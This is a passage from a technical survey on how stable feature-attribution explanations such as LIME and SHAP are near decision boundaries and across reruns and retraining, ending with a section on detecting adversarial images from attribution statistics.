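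Dhurandhar and colleagues designed LINEX to reduce this kind of variation. It resamples the altered copies into two sets and fits a linear model to each. If a feature's two coefficients have opposite signs, LINEX sets the feature's contribution to zero. If the signs agree, it uses the smaller coefficient. On a dataset of iris flowers, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring inputs was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX, and LINEX matched the classifier's output about as well as LIME did.

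Near the boundary, this caution can make an explanation stable by leaving out the features that flip the label most easily. Dhurandhar and colleagues give six examples, all images of clothing, shoes and bags that appear to be close to a class boundary. They blanked out the 15% of pixels that ranked highest in each explanation. All six labels changed with MeLIME, a variant of LIME that uses more realistic altered copies, for example from "sneaker" to "sandal", while none changed with LINEX. They describe such cases as rare, because in a broader test blanking out LINEX's top pixels changed more labels than blanking out MeLIME's did.

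### Different explanations for neighbouring inputs

A gradient attribution changes quickly where the score is strongly curved. If the input moves by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately *H*δ, where *H* is the score's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives). *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) measures this sensitivity by searching for the small input change that rotates the attribution most, with a penalty for changing the network's log-probabilities. The measure is 0 if the attribution's direction cannot change and about 2 if it can reverse.

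On photographs of ten kinds of object, the explanations of a ResNet50 network with ordinary training had an average sensitivity of 0.61. Training with a larger learning rate, which tends to produce less curved functions, reduced this to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Penalising steep gradients gave a sensitivity of 0.11 and an accuracy of 84%, but took about four times as much computation. Replacing the network's activation functions with smoother ones after training reduced sensitivity to 0.00 but lowered accuracy to 10%, which is chance level, so low sensitivity alone does not show that a classifier is useful.

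Attributions also depend on the shape of the decision boundary. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, the gradient can rank cholesterol first for one patient and sodium for the other. With a smoother boundary, the two explanations agree.

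#### GPEC

Hill and colleagues developed GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty) to warn readers about such cases. An analyst supplies a classifier, a set of inputs and their attributions from any method. GPEC then works as follows:

1. It finds a sample of points on the decision boundary and estimates the distance between each pair, *d*_geo, measured along the boundary. On a flat boundary this is the straight-line distance, but on a jagged one it is longer.
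2. It converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−λ*d*_geo), so two points are less similar if the boundary between them is longer.
3. For each input, it gives every boundary point a weight proportional to exp(−ρ*D*²), where *D* is the distance from the input. The similarity of two inputs is the weighted average similarity of their boundary points.
4. It uses these similarities in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the attribution of a new input from the attributions supplied and also gives the variance of that prediction.

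The settings λ and ρ control how quickly similarity and weight fall with distance. The variance is the reported uncertainty:

$$V(x^*)=k(x^*,x^*)-k(X,x^*)^\top\,[K+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x^*)$$

Here *x*\* is the new input, *X* is the set of supplied inputs, *k* is the similarity from step 3, and *K* contains the similarities between the supplied inputs. The term σ² measures how much each supplied attribution varies across reruns. The uncertainty is high if the new input resembles few of the supplied inputs or if the supplied attributions are noisy.

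GPEC infers from the boundary's shape that neighbouring explanations might differ, but it doesn't check whether they do, because its formula doesn't contain the attributions.

A prediction can be extremely borderline and still have a low GPEC uncertainty, because that uncertainty does not measure the margin. If the boundary is flat, moving an input straight towards it changes the squared distance to every boundary point by the same amount. The weights on those points are normalised to sum to one, so neither they nor the uncertainty change.

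In one test, Hill and colleagues constructed a boundary that oscillates faster towards the centre. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest in the central region, while four other methods did not detect the added complexity. They also simplified classifiers by penalising large decision trees or large weights. GPEC's average uncertainty then fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on credit data and from 0.24 to 0.08 on handwritten digits, but barely changed on CIFAR-10 photographs (0.029 to 0.028). Uncertainty from two competing methods, BayesSHAP and BayesLIME, also fell on the digits. These results show that GPEC's uncertainty tracks the complexity of the boundary, but not that explanations with high uncertainty are wrong.

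Once trained, GPEC is fast. It took 13 seconds to produce uncertainty estimates for 100 digits, compared with almost 12 hours for BayesSHAP.

### Fitting a linear model to the boundary

LIME samples around the input, so if the boundary is far away, few or none of its samples may be on the other side. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead places the samples next to the boundary, which it finds using adversarial attacks, as the boundary attributions of Wang and colleagues also do.

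ABLE adds small random noise to the input to create 150 neighbouring points. From each neighbour, an attack looks for a minimal change that flips the label, which gives a point just across the boundary. A second attack starts from that point and moves back to the original label, which gives a pair of points with the boundary between them. ABLE then fits a logistic regression model to the 150 pairs and uses its coefficients as the explanation. These coefficients estimate the direction of the boundary, so they describe sensitivity to each feature, not how far the feature has moved the score from a baseline.

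Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE, each with a different attack, on six tabular datasets and three types of neural network. They measured fidelity by how well the fitted model predicted the network's probabilities near the input (*R*²). They measured stability by the Jaccard index (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) between the five most important features before and after adding noise to the input.

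| | Average fidelity | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE, four versions | 0.83–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GLIME | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| USLIME | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CALIME | 0.61 | 0.44 |

GLIME, USLIME and CALIME are variants of LIME that sample differently. A version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The comparison is imperfect because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighbourhood, so ABLE and LIME predicted the network's output in different places.

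The advantage in stability is much smaller. The least stable version of ABLE scored 0.901, below GLIME's 0.903. The index also has a high minimum when there are few features. One dataset has only six, and any two lists of five of them share at least four, so the index cannot fall below 0.67 there. Khadka and colleagues chose the test inputs at random and did not report borderline predictions separately, so it is unclear whether ABLE helps most near the boundary or far from it.

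### Measures of explanation stability

The standard measure compares how much an attribution changes with how much the input changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, write it as

$$S(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\|e_x-e_{x'}\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where *e*ₓ is the attribution for *x*, and *x′* ranges over nearby inputs with the same label. A function has a Lipschitz constant of *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input, so *S* is a local version of this constant for the explanation. A higher value means a less stable explanation.

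For a linear score, *S* is the largest absolute weight, whatever the margin. It is 1 in case A and 0.1 in case B, so the explanation in case B is ten times as stable, although its label is ten times as fragile when every feature shifts. Dividing all the log-odds by ten makes *S* ten times smaller but leaves every label and flip distance unchanged if the threshold is zero.

Like Kiourti and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues object that a model may behave differently on similar inputs. They propose three relative measures, which divide the percentage change in the attribution by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the network's internal representation, or the change in its logits. The version for logits is

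$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|(e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\big\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\,\epsilon\big)}$$

where *h* gives the logits, the division in the numerator is done feature by feature, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If an attribution changes a lot while the logits barely move, the measure is high. If the logits move a lot as well, the same change in the attribution counts for less.

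Percentages avoid the rescaling problem in the numerator but create another problem for diffuse attributions. A contribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 changes by 200%, the same as one that goes from 1 to 3. An attribution with many contributions near zero can therefore appear very unstable even if its few large contributions hardly change.

Agarwal and colleagues compared seven attribution methods, including random attributions as a control, on credit, bail and income data. They used 100 test inputs from each dataset and 50 altered copies of each input. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable overall when they measured change in the attributions relative to change in the network's internal representation or output.

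All these measures exclude copies with a different label. If the boundary near a borderline input is roughly flat, this can exclude almost half of the copies. The measures then track how the explanation varies on one side of the boundary, but not how it changes when the input crosses to the other side.

#### Bounds for removal-based methods

Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much the attributions from removal-based methods, such as leave-one-out and Shapley values, can change. They assume that the model has a Lipschitz constant of *L*. If absent features take baseline values or draws from the whole dataset, the model's output with any subset of features present has the same constant. For Shapley values with *d* features, this leads to

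$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

The same limit applies to leave-one-out. RISE, which averages the output over the subsets that include a feature, has a limit half as large.

If absent features instead take values that are plausible given the features still present, *L* becomes *L* + 2*BM*, where *B* is the largest possible output (1 for probabilities) and *M* limits how quickly the plausible values change with the known ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features, *M* is 0 if they are independent and about 1.5 if their correlation is 0.9. In the correlated case, the constant becomes about *L* + 3.1. A small change in one feature can change which values are plausible for the other, so the attribution may change even if the model is very smooth.

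These limits can be very loose. Cases A and B both have 100 features and *L* = 1, so the limit on the change in their Shapley values is 20 times the change in the input. The actual change is at most equal to the input change in case A and at most a tenth of it in case B. A smoother model can still help with both kinds of stability, because reducing *L* without reducing the margin lowers the limit on how fast the explanation can change and increases the distance within which the label cannot flip.

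### Whether an explanation should change with the label

Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should differ between two inputs if the model behaves differently on them. Dhurandhar and colleagues put more weight on consistency, especially when people use explanations to decide what to change. They argue that it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to increase their salary and a nearly identical applicant to decrease theirs.

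Whether attributions should change at the decision boundary depends on whether the features' effects change there, not on the label alone. A linear classifier's feature contributions to a fixed class correctly stay almost the same as the label flips, because every feature has the same effect on both sides. In the function with a jump at *x*₁ = 0, the Shapley value of feature 2 changes from −0.75 to 3.75 at the boundary, which correctly reflects that increasing *x*₂ lowers the score on one side and raises it on the other. Smoothing out this change would make the attributions more consistent but less accurate.

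Attributions can also appear to change because the software always explains the predicted class. With two classes, the log-odds of one class are the negative of the other's, so every contribution switches sign when the label flips. In case B, the contributions would go from +0.005 to −0.005 at the boundary, even though the classifier treats the two inputs almost identically. Analysts comparing explanations across a boundary should therefore explain the same class on both sides.

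### Uncertainty as a guide to which explanation to use

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose choosing the type of explanation according to why a prediction is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from classes that overlap in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data. One of their methods estimates both from an ensemble of models:

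$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\text{epistemic}$$

Here *p*ₖ is the set of class probabilities from model *k*, *K* is the number of models and *H* is the entropy in bits. Two models can average a probability of 0.5 whether they agree or disagree. If both give 0.5, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are about 0.29 and 0.71 bits.

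Under their proposal, a system gives no ordinary explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, and instead tells the user that the model lacks training data. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar input with a different label. If both are low, it shows a feature attribution. A borderline prediction would therefore usually get a counterfactual or no explanation, and attributions would be reserved for clearer cases.

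Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on ten tabular datasets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. They calculated the standard stability ratio for SHAP, using 30 nearby points for each input. Higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with less stable SHAP values in 27 of the 30 combinations of dataset and uncertainty estimate, but the rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. After they removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, 29 of the 30 correlations were positive. The removal raised one correlation from −0.31 to 0.52 but lowered seven others.

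These results suggest that attributions are often less stable for borderline predictions, although some of the effect could come from the output scale being explained. If SHAP explains probabilities, contributions change less when the prediction is confident, because probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. The stability ratio would then rise towards the boundary even for a linear classifier, whose log-odds contributions are equally stable everywhere.

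When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated from the labels of an input's nearest neighbours, higher uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This is partly a result of how uncertainty was measured, because the estimate is high when the neighbours have mixed labels, which already implies that an example with another label is close. With the ensemble estimate, eight of the ten correlations were negative, and most were weak.

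A close counterfactual also doesn't guarantee a short flip distance. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training example whose recorded label differs from the prediction as the counterfactual. Where classes overlap, the classifier may give that example the same label as the original input, and then moving all the way to the counterfactual would not change the prediction.

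## Why the ranking of many weak contributions changes between runs

An analyst who explains the same prediction twice can get different lists of the most important features. Methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate contributions from random samples, so the errors differ slightly between runs. These errors hardly matter when one feature contributes far more than the rest, but they can easily reorder contributions that are nearly equal.

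### How small errors reverse a ranking

Suppose the true contributions of two features differ by *g*, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The variances of the two errors add up, so the estimated difference varies around *g* with a standard deviation of *s*√2. The order reverses when the estimated difference is below zero, which has the probability

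$$P(\text{reversal})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two runs disagree with each other when exactly one of them reverses the order. If *p* is the probability of a reversal, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Gap between the contributions | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
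| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 *s* | 36% | 46% |
| *s* | 24% | 36% |
| 2 *s* | 8% | 14% |
| 3 *s* | 2% | 3% |

The formula does not include the margin, so an unstable ranking does not by itself mean that the label is close to flipping.

In Case B, 100 words each contribute 0.01, so even accurate estimates can produce an arbitrary ranking. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.001, most estimates are within 10% of the true value, and the straight-line distance between two runs' attributions is only about 0.014. But because all the words are tied, each of the 161,700 possible sets of three words is equally likely to be the top three, and two runs would almost never produce the same set.

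Partial ties have a milder effect. If two features clearly lead and five others are tied for third place, two runs produce the same top three one time in five.

The errors are often not independent. With a fixed baseline, a complete attribution always has the same total, so overestimating one contribution means underestimating others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that if *m* contributions have equal variances and a fixed sum, the variance of the difference between any two of them is *m*/(*m* − 1) times as large as it would be with independent errors. With only two features, this raises the chance of a reversal at *g* = *s* from 24% to 31%. With 100 features, the effect is negligible. Errors can also be positively correlated, for example when a method uses the same samples for every feature, which makes reversals rarer.

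### Repeated runs of SHAP on one model

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations vary in practice. They used four tabular datasets and five kinds of classifier: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (a method that builds trees in sequence), a standard neural network, and FT-Transformer (a neural network designed for tables). SHAP represented absent features with values from 100 background rows, a sample size common in the software's tutorials.

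Hwang and colleagues used separate random seeds to train the model and to choose the background rows, so they could keep a trained model fixed and explain each test input five times, or retrain the model and keep the explainer's settings fixed. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each input.

The researchers compared each pair of explanations by the straight-line distance between their attributions and the overlap between their top three features, among other measures. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random explanations. For distances, they divided a total contribution of 0.4 randomly among the features, with most of it going to a dominant group. For rankings, they shuffled a common ordering twice. They repeated both simulations with several settings and used the lowest average difference as the reference level.

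With random background rows and FT-Transformer, the results for a fixed model were:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Distance above reference | Top-three overlap worse than reference | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | about 0% | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | about 0% | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | about 0% | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | about 0% | 49% | 43% |

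The contrast between the distances and the rankings is real, but the distance reference is much harder to exceed than the ranking reference. Replacing a single feature in the top three exceeds the ranking reference, so the 49% is how often the list changed. For ten features, Hwang and colleagues' formula gives a lowest reference distance of about 0.125, whereas on Give Me Some Credit, explanations with 100 random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data.

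Some changes to a top-three list only swap the third and fourth features. To check whether the top feature also changed, Hwang and colleagues identified the feature with the largest average contribution over the five runs. It ranked first in 96 to 97% of individual runs on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70% on Give Me Some Credit. For about two thirds of the inputs in that dataset, the top feature was not the same in all five runs.

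Two explanations were less likely to list the same top features when the list was longer or the dataset had more features. On German Credit, the average share of pairs of explanations with different lists rose from 14% for the top two features to 46% for the top five. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, about 80% of pairs had different top-three lists. The number of features may not be the only cause, because that experiment also limited each explanation to ten nonzero contributions and sampled only a small fraction of the feature subsets.

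#### Borderline and confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and compared explanations of borderline predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) with those of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1). Explanations of borderline predictions generally varied more. However, confident predictions could also have very unstable rankings, and for several classifiers on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, their explanations varied more than those of borderline predictions.

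The study used SHAP to explain probabilities, so saturation may account for part of the difference in distances. Saturation does not affect the rankings this way, because dividing every contribution and every error by ten leaves the order unchanged.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that confident predictions have unstable rankings when many contributions are small and close together. By the reversal formula, this happens only if the gaps between contributions are small relative to the errors. They did not measure these gaps for individual predictions, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

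The feature ranking can be unstable even when the classifier is confident. For one applicant in the German Credit data, the classifier gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad credit risk, but the top three features differed in all ten comparisons between runs. In one run they were loan amount, existing credits and loan duration, and in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. This is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

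### Retrained models and other kinds of model

Retraining adds a different kind of variation, because each explanation may be correct for its own model. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on their two small datasets, but less on their two large ones. A wider range of models can fit a small dataset equally well.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset of 569 patients and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. Two measures of cell nucleus size that had a correlation of 0.98 reversed their order 48% of the time. Some of the variation came from using a different test set for each model. When all the models used the same test set, the share of feature pairs that reversed more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%.

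Correlated features do not always swap ranks when a model is retrained. In data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, none of which was unstable. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, a gap too large for retraining to reverse.

The reversal formula also applies to retraining if *s*√2 is replaced by the standard deviation of the difference across models. Caraker and colleagues tested it on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half that standard deviation. For smaller gaps it overestimated the reversal rate, predicting 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

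For neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, rerunning Kernel SHAP on one network made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable. These rankings average over many patients, which cancels much of the sampling error, so rerunning SHAP probably has a larger effect on a single patient's explanation than on these averages.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models disagree about which features matter more, no method can produce a complete ranking that stays the same across models and matches each of them. If one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, a fixed ranking of the two features must contradict one of the models. A method can either follow each model, in which case the ranking changes, or report a tie, in which case the ranking is incomplete.

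In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied a loan, the main reason for denial depended on which model produced the explanation.

Using a different kind of model can change the ranking further. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations from models that made the same predictions. In 35% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Explanations differed more between a tree-based model and a linear model than between two models of the same kind. A tree can represent an interaction, such as education mattering more for people with long work experience, while a linear model can only approximate it by giving separate weights to education, experience and related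 features.

Agreement between models can also reflect the explanation method. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME named the same leading feature for all 27 models of wine quality on nearly every test input, while SHAP's leading features differed in about a tenth of comparisons. The study attributes LIME's consistency to its local linear fits, which tend to find the same dominant feature in every model.

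### Whether concentration predicts disagreement

If near-ties cause rankings to change, classifiers should agree more often on the most important feature when one feature dominates. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) tested this with multi-label classifiers, which can give an input several labels at once, such as several topics for an email. White trained six kinds of classifier on five datasets and fitted a linear model to each classifier's predictions. A label's concentration is its largest absolute weight in the linear model divided by the average absolute weight.

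White then correlated concentration with how much the classifiers' own measures of feature importance disagreed:

| Dataset | Labels | Rank correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (emails) | 32 | −0.57 | 0.001 |
| Genbase (proteins) | 16 | −0.55 | 0.029 |
| Emotions (music) | 6 | −0.49 | 0.329 |
| Yeast (genes) | 12 | −0.19 | 0.549 |
| Scene (photographs) | 6 | −0.09 | 0.872 |

All five correlations have the expected sign, with more concentrated labels showing less disagreement. Only the first two are statistically significant, and only Enron's would remain so after a standard correction for testing five datasets. The other three datasets have just 6 to 12 labels each, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

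Two Enron labels illustrate the pattern. For one, the largest weight was about ten times the average, and three different classifiers ranked the same word first. For the other, the largest weight was about six times the average, and the 20 most important words for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour classifier did not overlap.

The correlations are not directly comparable, because White measured disagreement differently for different datasets. For Enron and Genbase, two classifiers counted as agreeing if they had the same top feature. For Yeast and Scene, they also counted as agreeing if their top features came from the same correlated group. For Emotions, White compared the full rankings. White also measured concentration for each label across a whole dataset, so the study does not test whether a single borderline prediction with a diffuse attribution has a less stable explanation.

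### More samples and exact calculation

Drawing more samples is the most direct way to reduce sampling error, but near-ties make it expensive. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples per feature needed to settle the order of two contributions:

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{g}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

Here *g* is the estimated gap, σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single samples for the two features, and *z* is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.5, a gap of 0.1 requires about 190 samples and a gap of 0.01 about 19,000, while an exact tie can't be resolved with any number of samples.

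Goldwasser and Hooker also developed a test that checks a finished ranking from the top down and stops at the first rank it cannot confirm. They applied it to SHAP explanations of neural networks. On German Credit, at a 5% error rate, the test could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Even at a 20% error rate, the median number of confirmed ranks was two.

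The test assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Kernel SHAP's errors do not fully meet this assumption, but in 50 runs on each of 30 inputs per dataset, the test's error rates stayed within the chosen limits.

An analyst can save computation by taking extra samples only for features whose order is unclear, as Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm does. In one prediction of whether a person had a high income, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that the initial 100 samples were enough to establish its place. The algorithm used its remaining samples on features with closer scores.

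Using more background rows also makes the ranking more stable. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments on Give Me Some Credit with FT-Transformer, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 random rows reduced the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49% to 19%. However, this requires substantial computing time, since explaining the 9,000 test inputs once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor even with only 100 background rows.

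On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows eliminated almost all the disagreement. The dataset has only eight features, so Kernel SHAP could also evaluate all 256 feature subsets without sampling. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, of which Kernel SHAP used at most 1,024. Even with the full background, about 9 to 13% of pairs still had different top-three lists for the two kinds of neural network with most background methods.

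For classifiers built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly, without sampling subsets of features. Hwang and colleagues could therefore have avoided much of the variation they found in tree models, but they used sampling so that they could compare all the classifiers in the same way. Exact calculation does not prevent changes after retraining. Caraker and colleagues used TreeSHAP for their XGBoost models, and the two measures of nucleus size still reversed their order almost half the time.

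### Fixed and clustered backgrounds

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but does not make the ranking more accurate. A different seed may produce a different ranking, and an analyst who always uses the same seed will not see the difference.

Another option is to summarise the training data with cluster centres instead of drawing random rows. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also means that SHAP compares an applicant with a set of typical profiles instead of with the actual people in the data.

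For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations with clustered backgrounds had different top three features from an explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6% of those with random backgrounds. The stability of the clustered explanations therefore does not show that they match the full-data result, though they are not necessarily wrong, since the analyst chooses the baseline.

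### Averages, groups and ranges

Averaging explanations over several retrained models reduces the variation between runs, but near-ties require many models. Caraker and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of a reversal to 5% takes 2.71 times the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the gap. If the gap is a tenth of the standard deviation, that means 271 models.

The two nearly tied measures of nucleus size still reversed order 30% of the time when averaged over 25 models. The rate was zero for averages over 50 models, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models in total, so this is weak evidence that the order was settled. An average also describes a group of models rather than the one that made the decision.

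Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose a ranking that rewards stability directly. They retrain the model on random resamples of the data and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values in every run. The score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where *P*₀ⱼ is the share of runs in which feature *j* contributes nothing, *m*ⱼ is the median of its nonzero totals, and *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of its totals. A feature ranks highly if it contributes often, strongly and consistently.

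In a simulation with 10 informative features among 1,000, an ordinary SHAP run placed four of these 10 in the top 12 and gave the strongest one a score of zero. RoSHAP placed eight in the top 12 with either 10 or 1,000 resamples. But RoSHAP ranks features over a whole dataset, so it cannot determine the ranking for one borderline prediction. It also cannot produce a clear order where none exists. On a dataset of musk molecules, many features had similar scores, and Xiang and colleagues found that the choice of ranking method hardly affected the accuracy of models built from the selected features.

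Reports can also leave ties unresolved. The method in *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) ranks one feature above another only if all well-performing models agree. In the paper's example, two features had exactly the same true effect on a prediction, but four of five neural networks ranked the second above the first. Averaging across the networks would have made this chance result of training look like a real difference. The method reports only that both features matter more than the remaining two.

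Requiring unanimity may leave most features unranked when there are many weak contributions. That would accurately describe case B, where no word matters more than another. For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total contribution and describing its members as interchangeable.

If a report must list individual features, it can include the range of results over several runs. Hwang and colleagues give such a report for the German Credit applicant with the unstable explanation:

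| Feature | Median contribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

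The ranges overlap so much that the order of the medians means little. Five runs can also miss unusual results. Existing credits reached the top three only once, so an analyst who stopped after two or three runs could easily have missed this.

Repeated runs also help analysts compare explanations from two versions of a model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when a model receives numerical features in bands instead of as exact values. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between reruns on the same data, so comparing one run from each version could not have distinguished the effect of the bands from sampling noise.

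## Whether the shape of an attribution predicts a label change

An analyst who sees a very diffuse attribution, or one dominated by a single feature, may read its shape as a sign of how easily the label would flip. This assumes that some statistic of the contributions, such as their concentration or spread, distinguishes predictions that will flip from those that won't.

Testing whether the shape of an attribution predicts a label change requires first choosing a kind of input change, because removing one feature flips case A but not case B, while shifting every feature slightly flips case B before case A.

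*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives some theoretical reason to doubt that the shape of an attribution predicts a label change. It covers complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. With these methods, users cannot in general tell from the attribution whether a prediction is sensitive to a feature, or whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. These limits concern what an attribution guarantees across all possible models. A statistic computed from the attribution could still predict label changes for the classifiers people actually train, so the question needs experiments.

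### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes the input using a different operation from the one that produced the contributions, then runs the classifier again and records the label. If a leave-one-out contribution exceeds the margin, deleting that feature flips the label by definition, so an experiment that deletes the same feature only repeats the original calculation.

Kalita and Singh point out a similar problem with testing their bound, which relates the margin to how far the logits move. If a researcher measures that movement on an altered image and then checks whether the same altered image obeys the bound, the proof guarantees that it will.

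A fair test also has to show a gain over the margin alone, which an analyst gets for free with the prediction. Suppose 40 of 100 borderline predictions flip, but only 2 of 100 confident ones do. A statistic that is high for every borderline prediction and low for every confident one would then have an AUROC of 0.79, although it adds nothing to the margin. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile prediction ranks above a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking works better in reverse.)

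The statistic should also vary between predictions of the same classifier. Wang and colleagues note that image networks trained to resist attacks tend to have more concentrated attributions than ordinary networks, but this doesn't show which of one network's predictions are fragile. The same limit applies to the evenness measure in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), which is based on the share of the total held by the *k* largest contributions and is averaged over many samples.

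### Detecting attacked images by the spread of contributions

An early use of attribution statistics was to detect adversarial examples. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) set each pixel of an image to zero in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They found that these leave-one-out contributions varied more in attacked images than in natural ones, and flagged images whose interquartile range (the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles) exceeded a threshold. The standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) worked almost as well.

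Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. Saturation could explain much of the effect more simply. The network is usually very confident about natural images, but an attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just across the decision boundary. Saturation would shrink the natural image's contributions to the predicted probability, so the attacked image could have a much larger interquartile range even if the two images' contributions were the same in log-odds.

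If so, a threshold on the margin might have caught many of the same images, but Yang and colleagues did not include the margin among the detectors they compared. They found that the interquartile range worked poorly when the attacks produced varying levels of confidence in the wrong label, which fits this explanation.

To handle such attacks, the full ML-LOO method also computes leave-one-out contributions to neurons in the network's middle layers. A logistic regression model, trained on 1,000 attacked images and their originals, combines the interquartile ranges from these neurons. On 1,000 new pairs per attack, the method had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 against three common attacks on handwritten digits and small photographs.

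One of their experiments comes close to matching images by margin. They varied the strength of an attack so that the attacked images had about the same range of confidence as the originals. ML-LOO's AUROC fell to 0.84, while three other detectors scored 0.62 to 0.65. It detected 25% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 1% on natural images. The middle layers therefore seem to contain information that the output confidence lacks. But ML-LOO relies on a trained combination of many internal measurements, which a reader of an ordinary attribution doesn't have. Its AUROC was also only 0.71 on attacked images that had barely crossed the boundary.

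ML-LOO learned to distinguish attacked images from natural ones. Each natural image in these tests had an almost identical attacked copy with a different label, so the natural image's label was also easy to flip. Even a perfect detector of attacked images would therefore not predict label changes.

#### A later re-examination

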